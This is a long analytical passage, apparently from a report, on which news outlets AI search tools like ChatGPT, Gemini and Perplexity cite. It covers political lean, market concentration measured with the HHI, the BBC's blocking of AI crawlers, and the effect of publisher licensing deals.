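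Searchable also found only one local title, Wales Online, among ChatGPT's 20 most-cited news sources for local questions, in 18th place. This is weaker evidence against ChatGPT than it seems, because the ranking favours outlets that cover many places. If the questions were split equally among 100 towns, a paper that covered one town and was cited in every answer about it would appear in only 1% of all answers. A national paper could overtake it by appearing in 2% of the answers about each town. A fairer measure would be how often answers about each place cite at least one outlet based there.

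The firm has a commercial interest in the finding because publishers who fear that AI tools ignore them are potential customers. The count may still be right, but that interest is a reason to want to see the definitions behind it.

Whether ChatGPT is wrong to cite the council depends on the question. If someone asks when a road will reopen or whether the council has approved a housing scheme, the council's notice is the original source. A newspaper report would mostly repeat it, and many careful readers would prefer the original. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers assessed an AI service that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union. In 15 of their 77 comments on web sources they had flagged as poor, the reviewers objected that the answer cited a secondary report when a primary source was available.

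ChatGPT seems to favour original sources outside local news too. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined answers to 651 queries about brands and found that 64% of ChatGPT's links went to the brands' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. If ChatGPT favours original sources in general, Searchable's result may not reflect how it treats local papers in particular.

The case for citing the local paper is stronger when the official body has a stake in the story. A council can report that it approved a scheme, but it has little reason to publicise the best arguments against the scheme. In Searchable's test, police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers to crime questions. A police force is the natural source for the number of burglaries it recorded, but a poor one for whether it investigated them properly. Minici and colleagues raised the same concern about Claude's preference for official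 sources, since governments put their own slant on what they publish. The newspaper also loses out if its reporter sat through the planning meeting and the answer links only to the minutes, because it gets neither the visit nor the credit.

The published results don't separate these kinds of question. Separating them would require checking, for each answer, whether a local report contained something important that the official page left out. In some places no such report would exist. The PINF's *Local News Report 2025* (2025) counted 27 local authority districts with no local news outlet and another ten without a dedicated one. Together, these districts are home to 4.4 million people.

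More links to local news would not always be an improvement. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive US House races. About half of the answers (19) cited websites that looked like local newspapers but promoted particular Democratic candidates. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. NPR could not find out who ran the sites. The test was small and covered only close races, but it shows how easily a website can pass for a local paper when few real ones compete with it.

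### Political lean

IPPR's counts suggested that ChatGPT cites the Guardian far more than right-leaning British titles, but IPPR did not score the outlets' politics. Yang did, using data on links shared by more than 1.5 million Twitter users whom researchers had matched to US voter registration records. Outlets shared mainly by Democrats score towards −1, and those shared mainly by Republicans towards +1. Yang classed outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning, those above 0.33 as right-leaning and the rest as centre. If the score were simply the Republican share of an outlet's links minus the Democratic share, an outlet would count as left-leaning when Democrats posted more than about two thirds of its links.

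| Company | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |

(Yang's text gives the centre figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but only this order makes the rows add up to about 100%.)

Yang describes this as a "pronounced liberal bias". Links to left-leaning outlets outnumbered links to right-leaning ones by about 20 to one for Perplexity and by more for the other two companies, but most links went to centrist outlets. It is also unclear what an unbiased result would be. As Yang notes, earlier audits of ordinary Google results also found a left lean, so AI tools may have picked up this lean from the search systems they use.

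The scores reflect the habits of American Twitter users, so they are hard to apply to Britain. Yang's list puts the Guardian in the centre, for example, but in Britain it is a centre-left paper. A British scale would therefore move the outlet ChatGPT cited most in IPPR's results from the centre to the left.

Minici and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places outlets on a scale from extreme left to extreme right, and compared each model with Google News. GPT-4o mini and Claude cited outlets somewhat further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini cited outlets slightly further to the left. This result and Yang's finding that OpenAI's models cited more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones can both be true if Google News itself leans left. Both studies also found that Google's models cited outlets further to the left than OpenAI's did, though neither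 measured the politics of the answers themselves.

The users of AI Search Arena showed no sign of caring about any of this. Yang took 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, and fitted a model that gives each answer a score based on its features. The chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

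Here a and b are the two scores. Longer answers tended to win, but neither the political lean nor the quality of the cited outlets had a detectable effect. A sample of this size could miss a weak preference, and people were judging whole answers rather than lists of sources. Still, a company that tunes its product to such votes would have little reason to change which outlets the product cites.

### Where the designs agree and where they clash

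The audits agree most clearly that OpenAI's models concentrate their citations on a few outlets. The top outlet in IPPR's test accounted for 27% of ChatGPT's news links, and the top outlet in Yang's data accounted for 22.8% of OpenAI's. In the comparison with Google News, GPT-4o mini cited the fewest outlets per topic.

The figures are much further apart for Google and Perplexity, whose top outlets received between 31% and 41% of news links in IPPR's test but only 3% to 4% in Yang's data. Much of this gap probably arises because IPPR asked about one country's news, while Yang pooled questions from around the world, which spreads the links over many countries' media. Counting websites of every kind, not just news outlets, spreads the links further. Xu and colleagues found that the 100 most-cited websites received 57% of the links in 7,583 AI Overviews, with the rest spread over 7,366 others,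 and concluded that AI Overviews draw on a broad range of sources. This is compatible with a tool relying on a handful of outlets for British politics.

The audits also agree that companies differ. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the 100 websites that each search system cited most, and found that OpenAI's search shared only 24% of them with AI Overviews. Carragher used commercial data on five AI systems to rank each country's outlets by how often each system cited them. The typical correlation between two systems' rankings was 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order, which seems to suggest more similarity. But a ranking ignores the size of the gaps between outlets. Two systems can both rank Reuters near the top while one gives it 23% of its news links and the other 2%, and a regular user would notice that difference.

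The audits differ on which outlet is cited most. For OpenAI, Reuters ranks first in Yang's data and second in IPPR's test. The Guardian leads only in IPPR's results, so its lead may be specific to British questions or to the autumn of 2025.

The size of the political lean is also unsettled, and the Icelandic study shows how easily such measurements can change. In 287 answers from the live service, the Icelandic outlets cited had audiences to the right of the population, and none of the answers cited the public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source. A few days later, the researchers put the same questions to the same model with a nearly identical prompt, but collected the links in a different format. The new answers showed no lean and included 50 links to RÚV.

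An audit's set-up can therefore produce a zero for a major broadcaster, so IPPR's zero for the BBC would be weak evidence on its own. For ChatGPT, other evidence supports it. OpenAI has acknowledged the BBC's refusal, and GPT-5 almost never cited the BBC even when every question came from a BBC story.

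## Are AI citations more concentrated than ordinary news reading?

People's own news reading is also concentrated. Carragher and co-author Kathleen Carley estimate that the BBC receives 40% of the traffic to British news websites with a known owner, almost the same as its 41% share of news links from Google AI Overviews in IPPR's test. So a large share for one outlet is not by itself evidence that AI tools have narrowed the range of news people see. Most comparisons do suggest that AI citations are more concentrated than people's own reading. The difference is moderate when the comparison is with all website traffic and clearer when it is with search.

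### Measuring concentration

Competition regulators use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one outlet has all the links, the HHI is 100² = 10,000. Ten outlets with 10% each give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large outlets much more weight than small ones. An outlet with 40% adds 1,600 points, while 40 outlets with 1% each add 40 points in total. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the "effective number" of outlets, which is how many outlets of equal size would produce the same score. For an HHI of 2,000, the effective number is five.

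The Guardian's 27% of news links on ChatGPT adds 27² = 729 points. The other outlets' contribution depends on their individual shares. If the runner-up had a quarter of the Guardian's share, in line with the average ratio that Tobitt reported, it would have 6.75%. No other outlet besides the Guardian would have more than that, so the remaining 73% of links could add at most 6.75 × 73 ≈ 493 points.

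| AI tool | Top outlet's share of news links | HHI from the top outlet alone | Highest possible HHI if the runner-up had a quarter of the top share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27% | 729 | 1,222 |
| Perplexity | 31% | 961 | 1,496 |
| Gemini | 37% | 1,369 | 1,952 |
| Google AI Overviews | 41% | 1,681 | 2,286 |

A tool whose runner-up came closer to the leader could score higher than the last column, since four to one is only the average.

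### How Britons found news before AI tools

In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, Nielsen calculated an HHI for each AI tool from IPPR's figures for the shares of that tool's top ten news brands. Nielsen compared these with the HHI of online news in Britain in 2017, separately for people who went straight to a news site and those who came through search, social media or aggregators (services such as Google News that collect stories from many outlets). The AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these routes. Nielsen also included television viewing and print circulation for reference.

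The 2017 figures come from *Concentration of online news traffic and publishers' reliance on platform referrals* (Nielsen and Fletcher, 2022), a study that used software to record which pages volunteers visited. Direct visits were highly concentrated, and visits through search, social media and aggregators were much less so. Presumably people who go straight to a news site choose one they already know, while a search shows them outlets they would not have thought of. If AI citations are as concentrated as Nielsen's figures suggest, AI tools differ sharply from search, the older way of finding news that they most resemble.

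The 2017 data are old and cover only computers, but Ofcom's *Ipsos Iris passive monitoring data analysis* (2022) found the same pattern in autumn 2021 with phones and tablets included. Ofcom tracked more than 13,000 people's visits to articles on the websites of 21 popular outlets. Direct visits made up 48% of the total and Google Search 17%. Direct visits were again the most concentrated, and search tended to be the least. The data did not show which links people clicked, so Ofcom inferred how they had reached each article. It tried four sets of rules, and the pattern held under all of them.

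Nielsen cautions that tracked reading and test prompts are not directly comparable, and the difference could matter a good deal. Someone who checks the BBC ten times a day adds ten visits to the human figures, while IPPR asked each of its questions once, however many people would ask it.

HHI scores based on ten brands also depend on whether the shares are percentages of all news links or only of links to those ten brands. If they are percentages of all news links, leaving out the smaller outlets barely lowers the HHI. Rescaling the ten shares to add up to 100% raises it. For example, if the top ten brands hold 80% of all news links, rescaling multiplies the HHI by (100/80)², or 1.56.

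The gap between AI tools and direct visits is less certain than the gap between AI tools and search. The Reuters Institute's *Mapping Online News Discovery for Computer Users in the UK*, which used 2017 tracking data, found that three brands accounted for 63% of the stories people read. Even with equal shares, those three would contribute 3 × 21² = 1,323 to the HHI, more than ChatGPT's highest score in the table above. The Reuters Institute warned that its data over-represent direct visits, because people rely more on social media when they use phones. Overall reading in 2017 was therefore probably less concentrated than these data suggest, but some AI tools' citations may be only slightly more concentrated than that reading was.

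Nielsen also cites a French study by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch, which used a somewhat different method. Nielsen says its scores were around 2,000, the level at which a market counts as highly concentrated. Similar scores in another country make it less likely that the British scores resulted from IPPR's particular questions. However, a score for AI tools alone cannot show whether they draw on a narrower range of outlets than French readers do.

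An HHI for a whole population is also a poor measure of what each person sees, as Ofcom pointed out. If half of a country reads only the Guardian and the other half reads only the Telegraph, the HHI is 5,000. If everyone then switches to an AI tool that splits its links equally between the two papers, the HHI stays at 5,000, but each person now sees links to both.

In Ofcom's data, the average person visited one news site or app a day. An answer in IPPR's test had roughly three links to journalism. A single AI answer may therefore draw on more outlets than many people visit in a day, even if the same few outlets appear in everyone's answers.

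### Citations and traffic in 77 countries

Carragher and Carley published the broadest comparison in October 2026. They started with Wikipedia's lists of the outlets that media companies own, found the outlets' websites, and added traffic estimates from the data firm SimilarWeb. After removing websites that were not news or had no recorded owner, they had 9,761 left. They report results for the 77 countries where they could identify at least five owners.

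They calculated the HHI both by outlet and by owner, because one company may own several outlets. If five newspapers each get 20% of traffic, the HHI by outlet is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If one company owns two of them and the other three have separate owners, the HHI by owner is 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. In the typical country, traffic was 1.30 times as concentrated by owner as by outlet.

Britain had 215 identified owners and an HHI of 1,877, slightly above the median of 1,715 for the 42 countries with the best data. The BBC's 40% share contributes 1,600 of those points. The true HHI and BBC share may be somewhat lower, because missing outlets make the others' shares look bigger. Carragher and Carley checked their British data against a directory from the Public Interest News Foundation and found that their data covered 54% of the titles owned by large companies but only 9% of the independent ones.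 However, small independent titles may not have enough traffic to change the figures much.

For AI citations they used counts from Ahrefs, a company that records how often AI answers cite each website. Its questions come from the "People also ask" boxes in Google's search results. For every country and AI system, they divided the HHI of citations by the HHI of traffic to the same outlets. A ratio of 1 means that the citations are exactly as concentrated as the traffic. These are the medians:

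| AI system | Ratio by outlet | Countries where citations were more concentrated, by outlet | Ratio by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 65 of 76 | 1.79 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 1.60 | 59 of 76 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 60 of 76 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 61 of 76 | 1.33 |
| Grok (xAI) | 1.23 | 51 of 76 | 1.11 |

If a country's traffic had an HHI of 1,000, equivalent to ten equal outlets, Gemini's ratio implies citations as concentrated as if there were fewer than five equal outlets, and ChatGPT's implies about seven. These differences are noticeable, but much smaller than the idea of AI tools relying on a handful of outlets might suggest. In a third of the countries, Grok's citations were no more concentrated than traffic.

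The AI systems also often favored different outlets from readers, rather than just exaggerating readers' existing habits. The most-cited outlet was the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries, and the typical correlation between a system's ranking of outlets and their ranking by traffic was 0.51. The correlation between two systems' rankings was 0.65, but it would be only about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51) if popularity with readers were all they had in common. Something else leads AI systems to similar outlets, perhaps overlapping search indexes or a shared preference for certain kinds of page.

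Language could explain the concentration, because the Ahrefs questions are mostly in English. When asked about Germany in English, AI systems may cite the few German outlets that publish in English, which would make the citations look concentrated even if questions in German produced a wide range. To check this, Carragher and Carley limited the comparison to outlets that publish in English. The ratio by outlet fell from 1.68 to 1.51, using the average of the five systems' scores, and the ratio by owner stayed at 1.38. Only 16 countries had enough of these outlets, but the check suggests that language explains at most a small part of the result.

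They also repeated the comparison using the AI Search Arena conversations that Yang analysed, which include many questions in other languages. The ratios by outlet were between 1.60 and 1.76 for models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. However, the comparison covered only 13 to 31 countries, depending on the model, and Google's result could have been due to chance. These results support the direction of the main finding but add little to the estimate of its size.

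Carragher and Carley acknowledge another possible distortion: AI systems cite few sources by design, so some extra concentration may be unavoidable. Part of this is a real feature of the tools. If an answer has room for five links, the sixth-best source never appears, however good it is. But small counts also inflate the HHI through chance alone. If n independent citations come from outlets with a true HHI of H, the expected measured value is

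H + (10,000 − H) / n

With a true HHI of 1,700 and 50 citations, the measured HHI would be about 1,866 on average, or 10% too high. With 5,000 citations, the error would be less than two points. Chance could explain much of a ratio like Grok's in small countries with few citations, but it would hardly affect the ratio in a country such as Britain unless its counts were small.

### If search traffic followed AI citations

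In October 2026, Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which brought the American news channels CBS News and CNN under one owner. Carragher and Carley estimate that the merger raised the concentration of US news traffic by 9.9%. If all traffic from ordinary search passed through Google AI Overviews and reached outlets in proportion to their citations, they estimate that US concentration would rise by 33.3%, more than three times as much. In the median country, it would rise by 26.3%.

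In the scenario, all search traffic shifts at once, and a partial shift would have a disproportionately small effect. If two outlets each had half of the traffic, moving all of the second outlet's traffic to the first would raise the HHI by 5,000, but moving half of it would raise the HHI by only 1,250. In general, moving a given fraction of the traffic produces at most that fraction of the full rise, so at least 30% of US search traffic (9.9 / 33.3) would have to follow AI citations to match the merger's effect.

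Xu and colleagues found that 13.7% of trending American searches returned an AI Overview. If the same share of search traffic were distributed across outlets in the way citations are, US concentration would rise by at most 4.6%, less than half the effect of the merger. The real share could be higher or lower, because the frequency of AI Overviews doesn't measure how much news traffic passes through them.

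The scenario also counts citations as visits. Most readers of an AI answer do not open its links, so much of the search traffic would disappear instead of moving to the cited outlets. That could also raise concentration, because direct visits would make up a larger share of those that remain. Suppose direct and search visits are equally common, and the BBC receives 50% of direct visits and 20% of search visits. Its overall share is 35%. If half of the search visits disappear, its share rises to 40%, whichever outlets the AI tool cites.

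*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) looked at visits instead of citations. It used estimates from the data firm Semrush of how many visits 8,082 news and media websites received from five AI tools and from ordinary search in 2025. The HHI was 57 for search and between 166 (Grok) and 475 (Perplexity) for the AI tools. All these scores are low because the list of websites is long and covers many countries, but visits from AI tools were about three to eight times as concentrated as visits from search. This supports the scenario's assumption that the visits AI tools send are concentrated, but the five tools did not include Google AI Overviews, so the scenario itself remains untested.

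A merger and a change in citations could also have different effects even if they raised the HHI by the same amount. The new owner of CBS News and CNN can merge their newsrooms or impose one editorial line on both. If AI Overviews sends more readers to CNN, the other outlets lose audience and income but keep their independence. Carragher and Carley argue that AI policy may now matter more than merger control, though they acknowledge they cannot yet show that traffic follows citations. Their figures are a good reason to monitor AI Overviews, but are too hypothetical to show that it is a greater threat than mergers.

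### Concentration and the quality of sources

A low HHI does not guarantee a free press or reliable sources. Turkey's news market has a lower HHI than Britain's, at 1,360, but Reporters Without Borders gives the country only 29 out of 100 for press freedom. An AI tool that spread its links evenly over a thousand unreliable websites would have an HHI of 10.

Zhou and colleagues found that concentration and reliability can rise together. They averaged Media Bias/Fact Check's factual reliability ratings for outlets, which run from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), weighting each outlet by its visits. Of the five AI tools, Perplexity had the most concentrated visits and the best average rating, 1.68, while Grok had the least concentrated visits and the worst rating, 2.18. Ordinary search was less concentrated than all five and had a worse rating, 2.50.

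Academic journals received 10% to 16% of visits from AI tools, compared with 1.7% of visits from search, while newspapers received a much smaller share from AI tools than from search. Some of the better rating probably comes from this replacement of newspapers with journals, so it does not establish that AI tools choose better newspapers. The ratings also apply to whole websites, so they do not measure whether an AI tool reported a particular article correctly.

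The BBC's absence from ChatGPT and Gemini shows how misleading the HHI can be. Imagine a tool that cited British outlets exactly in proportion to their traffic, except that it never cited the BBC. The other owners contribute 277 of Britain's 1,877 points. Without the BBC, they would divide all of the links instead of 60% of them, and the HHI would be

277 / 0.6² = 769

The tool would look less than half as concentrated as British readers' own news habits, but only because it left out the country's most popular news source. The same effect may partly explain ChatGPT's relatively low figures in IPPR's test.

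A fairer comparison for ChatGPT and Gemini is the British market without the BBC. That market has an HHI of 769, so its largest owner could have at most about 28% of the traffic, since 28² is 784. The Guardian received 37% of Gemini's news links, which is probably well above what its popularity with readers would explain. It received 27% of ChatGPT's, which is below the 28% maximum, so this comparison cannot show whether the same is true of ChatGPT.

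The test of GPT-5 by Suzgun and colleagues suggests that losing the BBC does not necessarily make answers less accurate. But readers get no link to check an answer against the BBC's report, and the tool may have no good source to cite for a story that only the BBC has covered.

Small outlets don't necessarily gain when a large one is absent. Zhou and colleagues found that websites that blocked Perplexity's crawler lost 46% to 48% of their visits from Perplexity. These visits went mainly to other websites of a similar size. Large publishers were more likely to block the crawler, so the large ones that remained gained most. Perplexity's HHI, a measure of concentration, rose from about 260 when it entered the data in December 2022 to about 590 at the end of 2025. Blocking explains only part of this rise, because the websites still open to Perplexity had become only slightly more concentrated.

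Readers can see a wider range of outlets by using several tools. If someone divided their questions equally among the four tools in IPPR's test, about 18% of the news links they saw would go to the BBC and at least 16% to the Guardian. Together these shares add 580 points to the HHI, about half of the 1,185 that the top outlet alone adds on the average tool. Carragher and Carley also concluded that people who consult several AI systems see a meaningfully wider range of outlets.

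Adding an AI tool from a different company should usually widen a reader's range of sources more than adding another from the same company, because Yang found that models from one company cite similar outlets. However, Google's two tools differed greatly in how often they cited the BBC in IPPR's test. In autumn 2025, a British reader who used both ChatGPT and Gemini would have seen no links to the BBC, even though the tools come from different companies. Adding an ordinary Google search to either one would often have turned up BBC links.

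## Why the BBC was missing and the Guardian came first

The BBC was missing from ChatGPT because it does not let OpenAI use its journalism in answers, and a similar refusal probably explains its absence from Gemini. The Guardian's first place on both tools is harder to explain. OpenAI pays the Guardian for a licence to use its journalism, and there is some evidence that ChatGPT links more often to licensed outlets. But that does not explain why the Guardian did almost as well on Gemini, which Google makes. It may also have helped that the Guardian's articles are free to read and that its biggest rival, the BBC, was absent from both tools.

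### The BBC's refusal

The BBC began blocking OpenAI before ChatGPT became a common way to look up the news. *The BBC is blocking OpenAI data scraping* (2023) described the block in October 2023, a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT search. The BBC still planned to work with companies on uses of generative AI.

OpenAI's reply to IPPR in City AM, that it respects the BBC's choice, confirms that the BBC's block explains its absence from ChatGPT's answers. Some BBC links have still appeared in OpenAI's products. In Yang's data from spring 2025, the BBC received 0.8% of the news links from OpenAI's models, slightly more than the Guardian. Perhaps the BBC was then blocking only the crawler that gathers training text, or perhaps the models found its pages through an outside search company. GPT-5 also cited the BBC in about four of the answers that Suzgun and colleagues collected in February 2026.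 These exceptions are too rare to cast doubt on the block as the reason IPPR found no BBC citations.

The BBC controlled access to its content in this case, and OpenAI went along with its decision. IPPR nevertheless blamed the BBC's absence partly on "murky rules", and Powell called it a warning sign about who controls access to information. IPPR makes a stronger point that households pay for BBC News through the licence fee, yet people who ask ChatGPT about the news get no link to it. Holding out may be worthwhile if it wins the BBC payment and clear credit. If no deal comes, the BBC will have given up readers to the outlets that ChatGPT can cite.

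### Gemini and Google AI Overviews

Of Google's two tools, Gemini never cited the BBC, while AI Overviews cited it more than any other outlet. In autumn 2025, a publisher could use Google-Extended to leave Gemini without losing its place in Google Search, but it could leave AI Overviews only by restricting or giving up its presence in Search. Few news sites could risk losing visits from Google Search, which accounted for 17% of the visits to popular news sites that Ofcom tracked in 2021.

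The BBC was therefore absent from Gemini, which it could opt out of freely, and prominent in AI Overviews, which it could not. Tobitt reported that the BBC uses robots.txt to block the crawlers of Perplexity and other AI companies, so a refusal is the most likely reason for its absence from Gemini too. This is an inference, whereas OpenAI has confirmed the refusal for ChatGPT. The main alternative explanation is that Gemini and AI Overviews choose pages differently, as Grossman and colleagues found they do, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain why the BBC appeared in more than half of the answers from AI Overviews and in none of the 100 from Gemini.

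The BBC's high score on AI Overviews therefore doesn't show that it had agreed to appear there. In 2026 the UK competition regulator made a rule that lets publishers leave AI Overviews without leaving Search, so the BBC's future presence there will be better evidence of whether it wants to be included.

### The dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity also cited the BBC more than any other news outlet, even though the BBC had instructed Perplexity's crawlers not to access its site and had threatened to sue. *BBC Threatens Legal Action Against Perplexity AI for Copyright Infringement* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, dates the threat to 20 June 2025.

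The BBC reported that it had written to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, demanding that the company stop using BBC content, delete any it held and propose compensation for past use. The Sun Malaysia, citing the Financial Times, reported that the BBC might otherwise seek an injunction. The BBC alleged that Perplexity's chatbot reproduced BBC material word for word, which it called a breach of copyright and of its terms of use. It also alleged that Perplexity was ignoring the BBC's robots.txt file, which disallowed two of the company's crawlers.

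The BBC was also worried about its reputation. Its researchers had found that four popular chatbots, including Perplexity, summarised news stories inaccurately. The BBC argued in the letter that such errors damaged the trust of the people who fund it.

Perplexity responded that the BBC would do anything to preserve Google's "illegal monopoly", but did not explain what Google had to do with the complaint. It also says it does not build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind AI tools, and so does not use websites to train them. This responds to the charge that it trained a model on BBC articles, but does not address whether it may use those articles to write answers, which is the use IPPR's test detected.

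Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, separately accused Perplexity of getting around robots.txt with "stealth, undeclared crawlers". Tobitt reported that Perplexity insisted it respects robots.txt, but said it also works with outside companies that run crawlers. It had updated its agreements with them to ensure that they respect the file too, particularly on news sites, which suggests that some had not always done so.

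IPPR ran its test four to five months after the BBC's letter and still found the BBC in 36% of Perplexity's answers. This does not prove that Perplexity ignored the block. A link shows that the tool had the address of a BBC page, but not how it obtained the text, and a headline and short extract from a search provider might have been enough. Zhou and colleagues found that websites that blocked Perplexity's crawler lost a little under half of their visits from Perplexity, so a blocked site can still receive links. If the updated agreements work as Perplexity says, a repeat of IPPR's test should find far fewer BBC links.

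In January 2026, Tobitt still described the BBC's legal action as only threatened. By June 2026, other publishers had brought around six court cases against Perplexity, the latest from CNN, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026).

### The BBC's position in 2026

The BBC does not appear to have dropped its blocks or signed a deal with OpenAI, Google or Perplexity during 2026, but it has taken steps towards licensing. In February, Lennox (2026) reported in *BBC, FT Want To Strike Licensing Deals With AI Developers* that the BBC had joined a coalition of British news brands that wants to set up licensing frameworks. The Reuters Institute names the group as SPUR and lists the Guardian and the Financial Times among its other founders. According to IBC, its aims include shared standards, easier licensing and channels through which AI developers can get rights-cleared journalism.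 The BBC therefore seems to object only to AI tools using its journalism without agreed terms.

The BBC also has a new director-general, Matt Brittin, who used to work at Google. In July, he and the BBC's chair, Samir Shah, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*BBC charter renewal*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Both argued, mainly about YouTube and similar platforms, that the BBC must go where its audiences are, and Shah added that it needs attribution and prominence there. When a committee member asked about legal guarantees of prominence on video platforms and "future AI interfaces", Brittin talked about televisions, cars and platform algorithms, and suggested that platforms could show a shelf of suitable news providers when people search for news.

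The same argument could justify letting ChatGPT cite the BBC, since many people now ask it about the news. But neither witness announced such a change, and publishers may soon find it easier to refuse access. CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) reported in October that AI companies had promised to follow a single standard instruction, so publishers would no longer need a separate command for each crawler.

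### The Guardian's deals with OpenAI and Google

OpenAI (2025) announced its partnership with the Guardian on 14 February 2025, about eight months before IPPR's test. ChatGPT would give users extended summaries of Guardian reporting, with attribution and links, and Guardian staff would get the business version of ChatGPT. The announcement includes no price or end date, though Tobitt reports that the Guardian receives compensation. The Financial Times had signed a similar agreement in April 2024, covering attributed summaries, quotations and links.

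IPPR suspected that licensing deals affect which outlets people see. It argued that if licensed publications are more prominent, smaller and local publishers could lose out because they are less likely to get a deal. In its press release, IPPR dropped the condition and said that AI tools "pay for and prioritise some outlets". OpenAI paid the Guardian and ChatGPT cited it most, but the test cannot establish that the payment caused the citations.

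Gemini's results are the main reason to doubt that the Guardian's OpenAI contract explains its high citation rate. Gemini cited the paper in 53% of answers, close to ChatGPT's 58%, and an OpenAI contract gives Google no reason to favour it. ChatGPT also cited The Sun in only one of IPPR's 100 answers, although OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) lists The Sun, The Times and The Sunday Times among the titles in a deal from May 2024.

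Yang's data also suggest that a licence does not bring prominence immediately and everywhere. The Guardian had already signed with OpenAI when the conversations Yang analysed took place, but it received just 0.6% of the news links from OpenAI's models. A licence could still have an effect later or within Britain, since many of the users were elsewhere and OpenAI may have needed time to put the deal into practice.

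The Guardian has had a financial relationship with Google for years, which complicates the comparison with Gemini. Before Gemini existed, the Guardian joined News Showcase, which pays publishers for content that appears in Google News. Google confirmed the British deal in an announcement, and Ponsford (2022), in *Guardian takes Google cash and signs up to News Showcase*, estimated that it was worth more than £5 million a year.

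A closer link to AI came on 10 December 2025, just after IPPR's test, when *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025) named the Guardian in a paid pilot programme for AI features in Google News, such as article overviews and audio briefings. It listed other organisations, including the Associated Press, as suppliers of real-time information to the Gemini app. However, Gehan reported in *Google Strikes Tough Negotiating Stance With Publishers on AI Licensing* that the pilot also offers publishers promotion in Gemini. Ponsford (2025) noted in *Google announces AI deals with publishers* that Google did not describe these arrangements as licensing.

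The pilot seems to contradict another claim in OpenAI's reply to IPPR, that it was "the only major AI company to enter partnerships with leading UK publishers". Google had named the Guardian as a partner more than a month earlier, though perhaps OpenAI was counting only licences.

Google's money could in theory explain the Gemini result, especially if Google and the Guardian were already testing features in the autumn. But no public evidence shows that it did, and it was not enough to put the Guardian above the BBC in AI Overviews. The Guardian's similar scores on ChatGPT and Gemini are good evidence that the OpenAI contract is not the whole explanation, though payment may still have some effect.

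### Do licensed outlets get more links?

A licence could raise an outlet's citations without any favouritism. It may give the AI company text that its crawler could not otherwise read, or require the company to credit the publisher whenever it uses an article. IPPR's worry about payment applies most directly to a third possibility, that the company ranks its partners above equally good sources it does not pay.

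In the best comparison so far, by Minici and colleagues, GPT-4o mini favoured OpenAI's partners more than other systems did on the same topics. The comparison does not show whether this was due to better access or deliberate preference.

A much larger study followed in August 2026. Press Ranger, which distributes press releases, and OtterlyAI, which sells AI search monitoring, matched 129.3 million citations from June 2026 with confirmed licensing agreements. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* that ChatGPT cited pages from OpenAI's partners an average of 10.2 times each and pages from unlicensed publishers 6.9 times, a difference of 48%. The firms found no comparable advantage for Google's partners on AI Overviews or for Perplexity's partners on Perplexity.

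OpenAI mostly signs well-known English-language publishers, which might attract more citations anyway. Two other results suggest that this matters. The gap was 112% for publishers that had signed only with OpenAI, so it must have been below 48% for those that had also signed with other AI companies. Both groups had an OpenAI licence, so something else about the publishers made a large difference.

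OpenAI's partners also had a 46% lead across all seven AI platforms in the study combined, almost as large as their lead on ChatGPT. ChatGPT supplied 57.9% of their citations. If they had led by 48% there and had no lead anywhere else, the combined lead would have been only about 23%:

1 / (0.579/1.48 + 0.421) ≈ 1.23

This is a rough check, because the platforms do not all cite the same pages. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's partners did well on tools whose makers were not bound by those contracts.

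Another weakness of the study's measure, citations per cited page, is that it leaves out pages ChatGPT never cited, so it can miss the main benefit of a licence. Suppose ChatGPT cites 100 of a publisher's pages ten times each before a deal, and 200 pages eight times each afterwards. The publisher's citations rise from 1,000 to 1,600, but its score falls from ten to eight.

The study also was not mainly about the kind of journalism IPPR tested. Best-of lists, buying guides and product reviews accounted for 46.9% of the citations to licensed publishers. The two firms sell services to people who want more visibility, and they have not published how they chose the unlicensed publishers for comparison.

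Abu-Fadel also mentions a Press Gazette analysis of Tollbit data, which found that people clicked on ChatGPT's links to OpenAI's partners at about seven times the rate for other publishers. That could mean ChatGPT displays partners' links more prominently, but readers may also be more willing to click on a famous name.

These comparisons are getting harder to make for Google. In August, Ponsford (2026) reported in *The prisoner's dilemma* that Google was offering most major British publishers confidential deals covering training, grounding and its AI Mode search feature, and that many were signing. A researcher who relies on public announcements will count some of these publishers as unlicensed. If the deals raise citations, this mistake will raise the average for the "unlicensed" group and make the effect look smaller than it is.

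### Search ranking and paywalls

The Guardian has advantages that don't depend on a contract. It publishes a lot, doesn't put its articles behind a paywall, and has a large archive of explainers that suits questions like IPPR's. Search engines may therefore rank it highly, and the agent that Selvam and Ghosh built cited pages at the top of the results about twice as often as those in fifth place. This would explain why the Guardian did well on two tools from different companies. IPPR did not record ordinary search results for its questions, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

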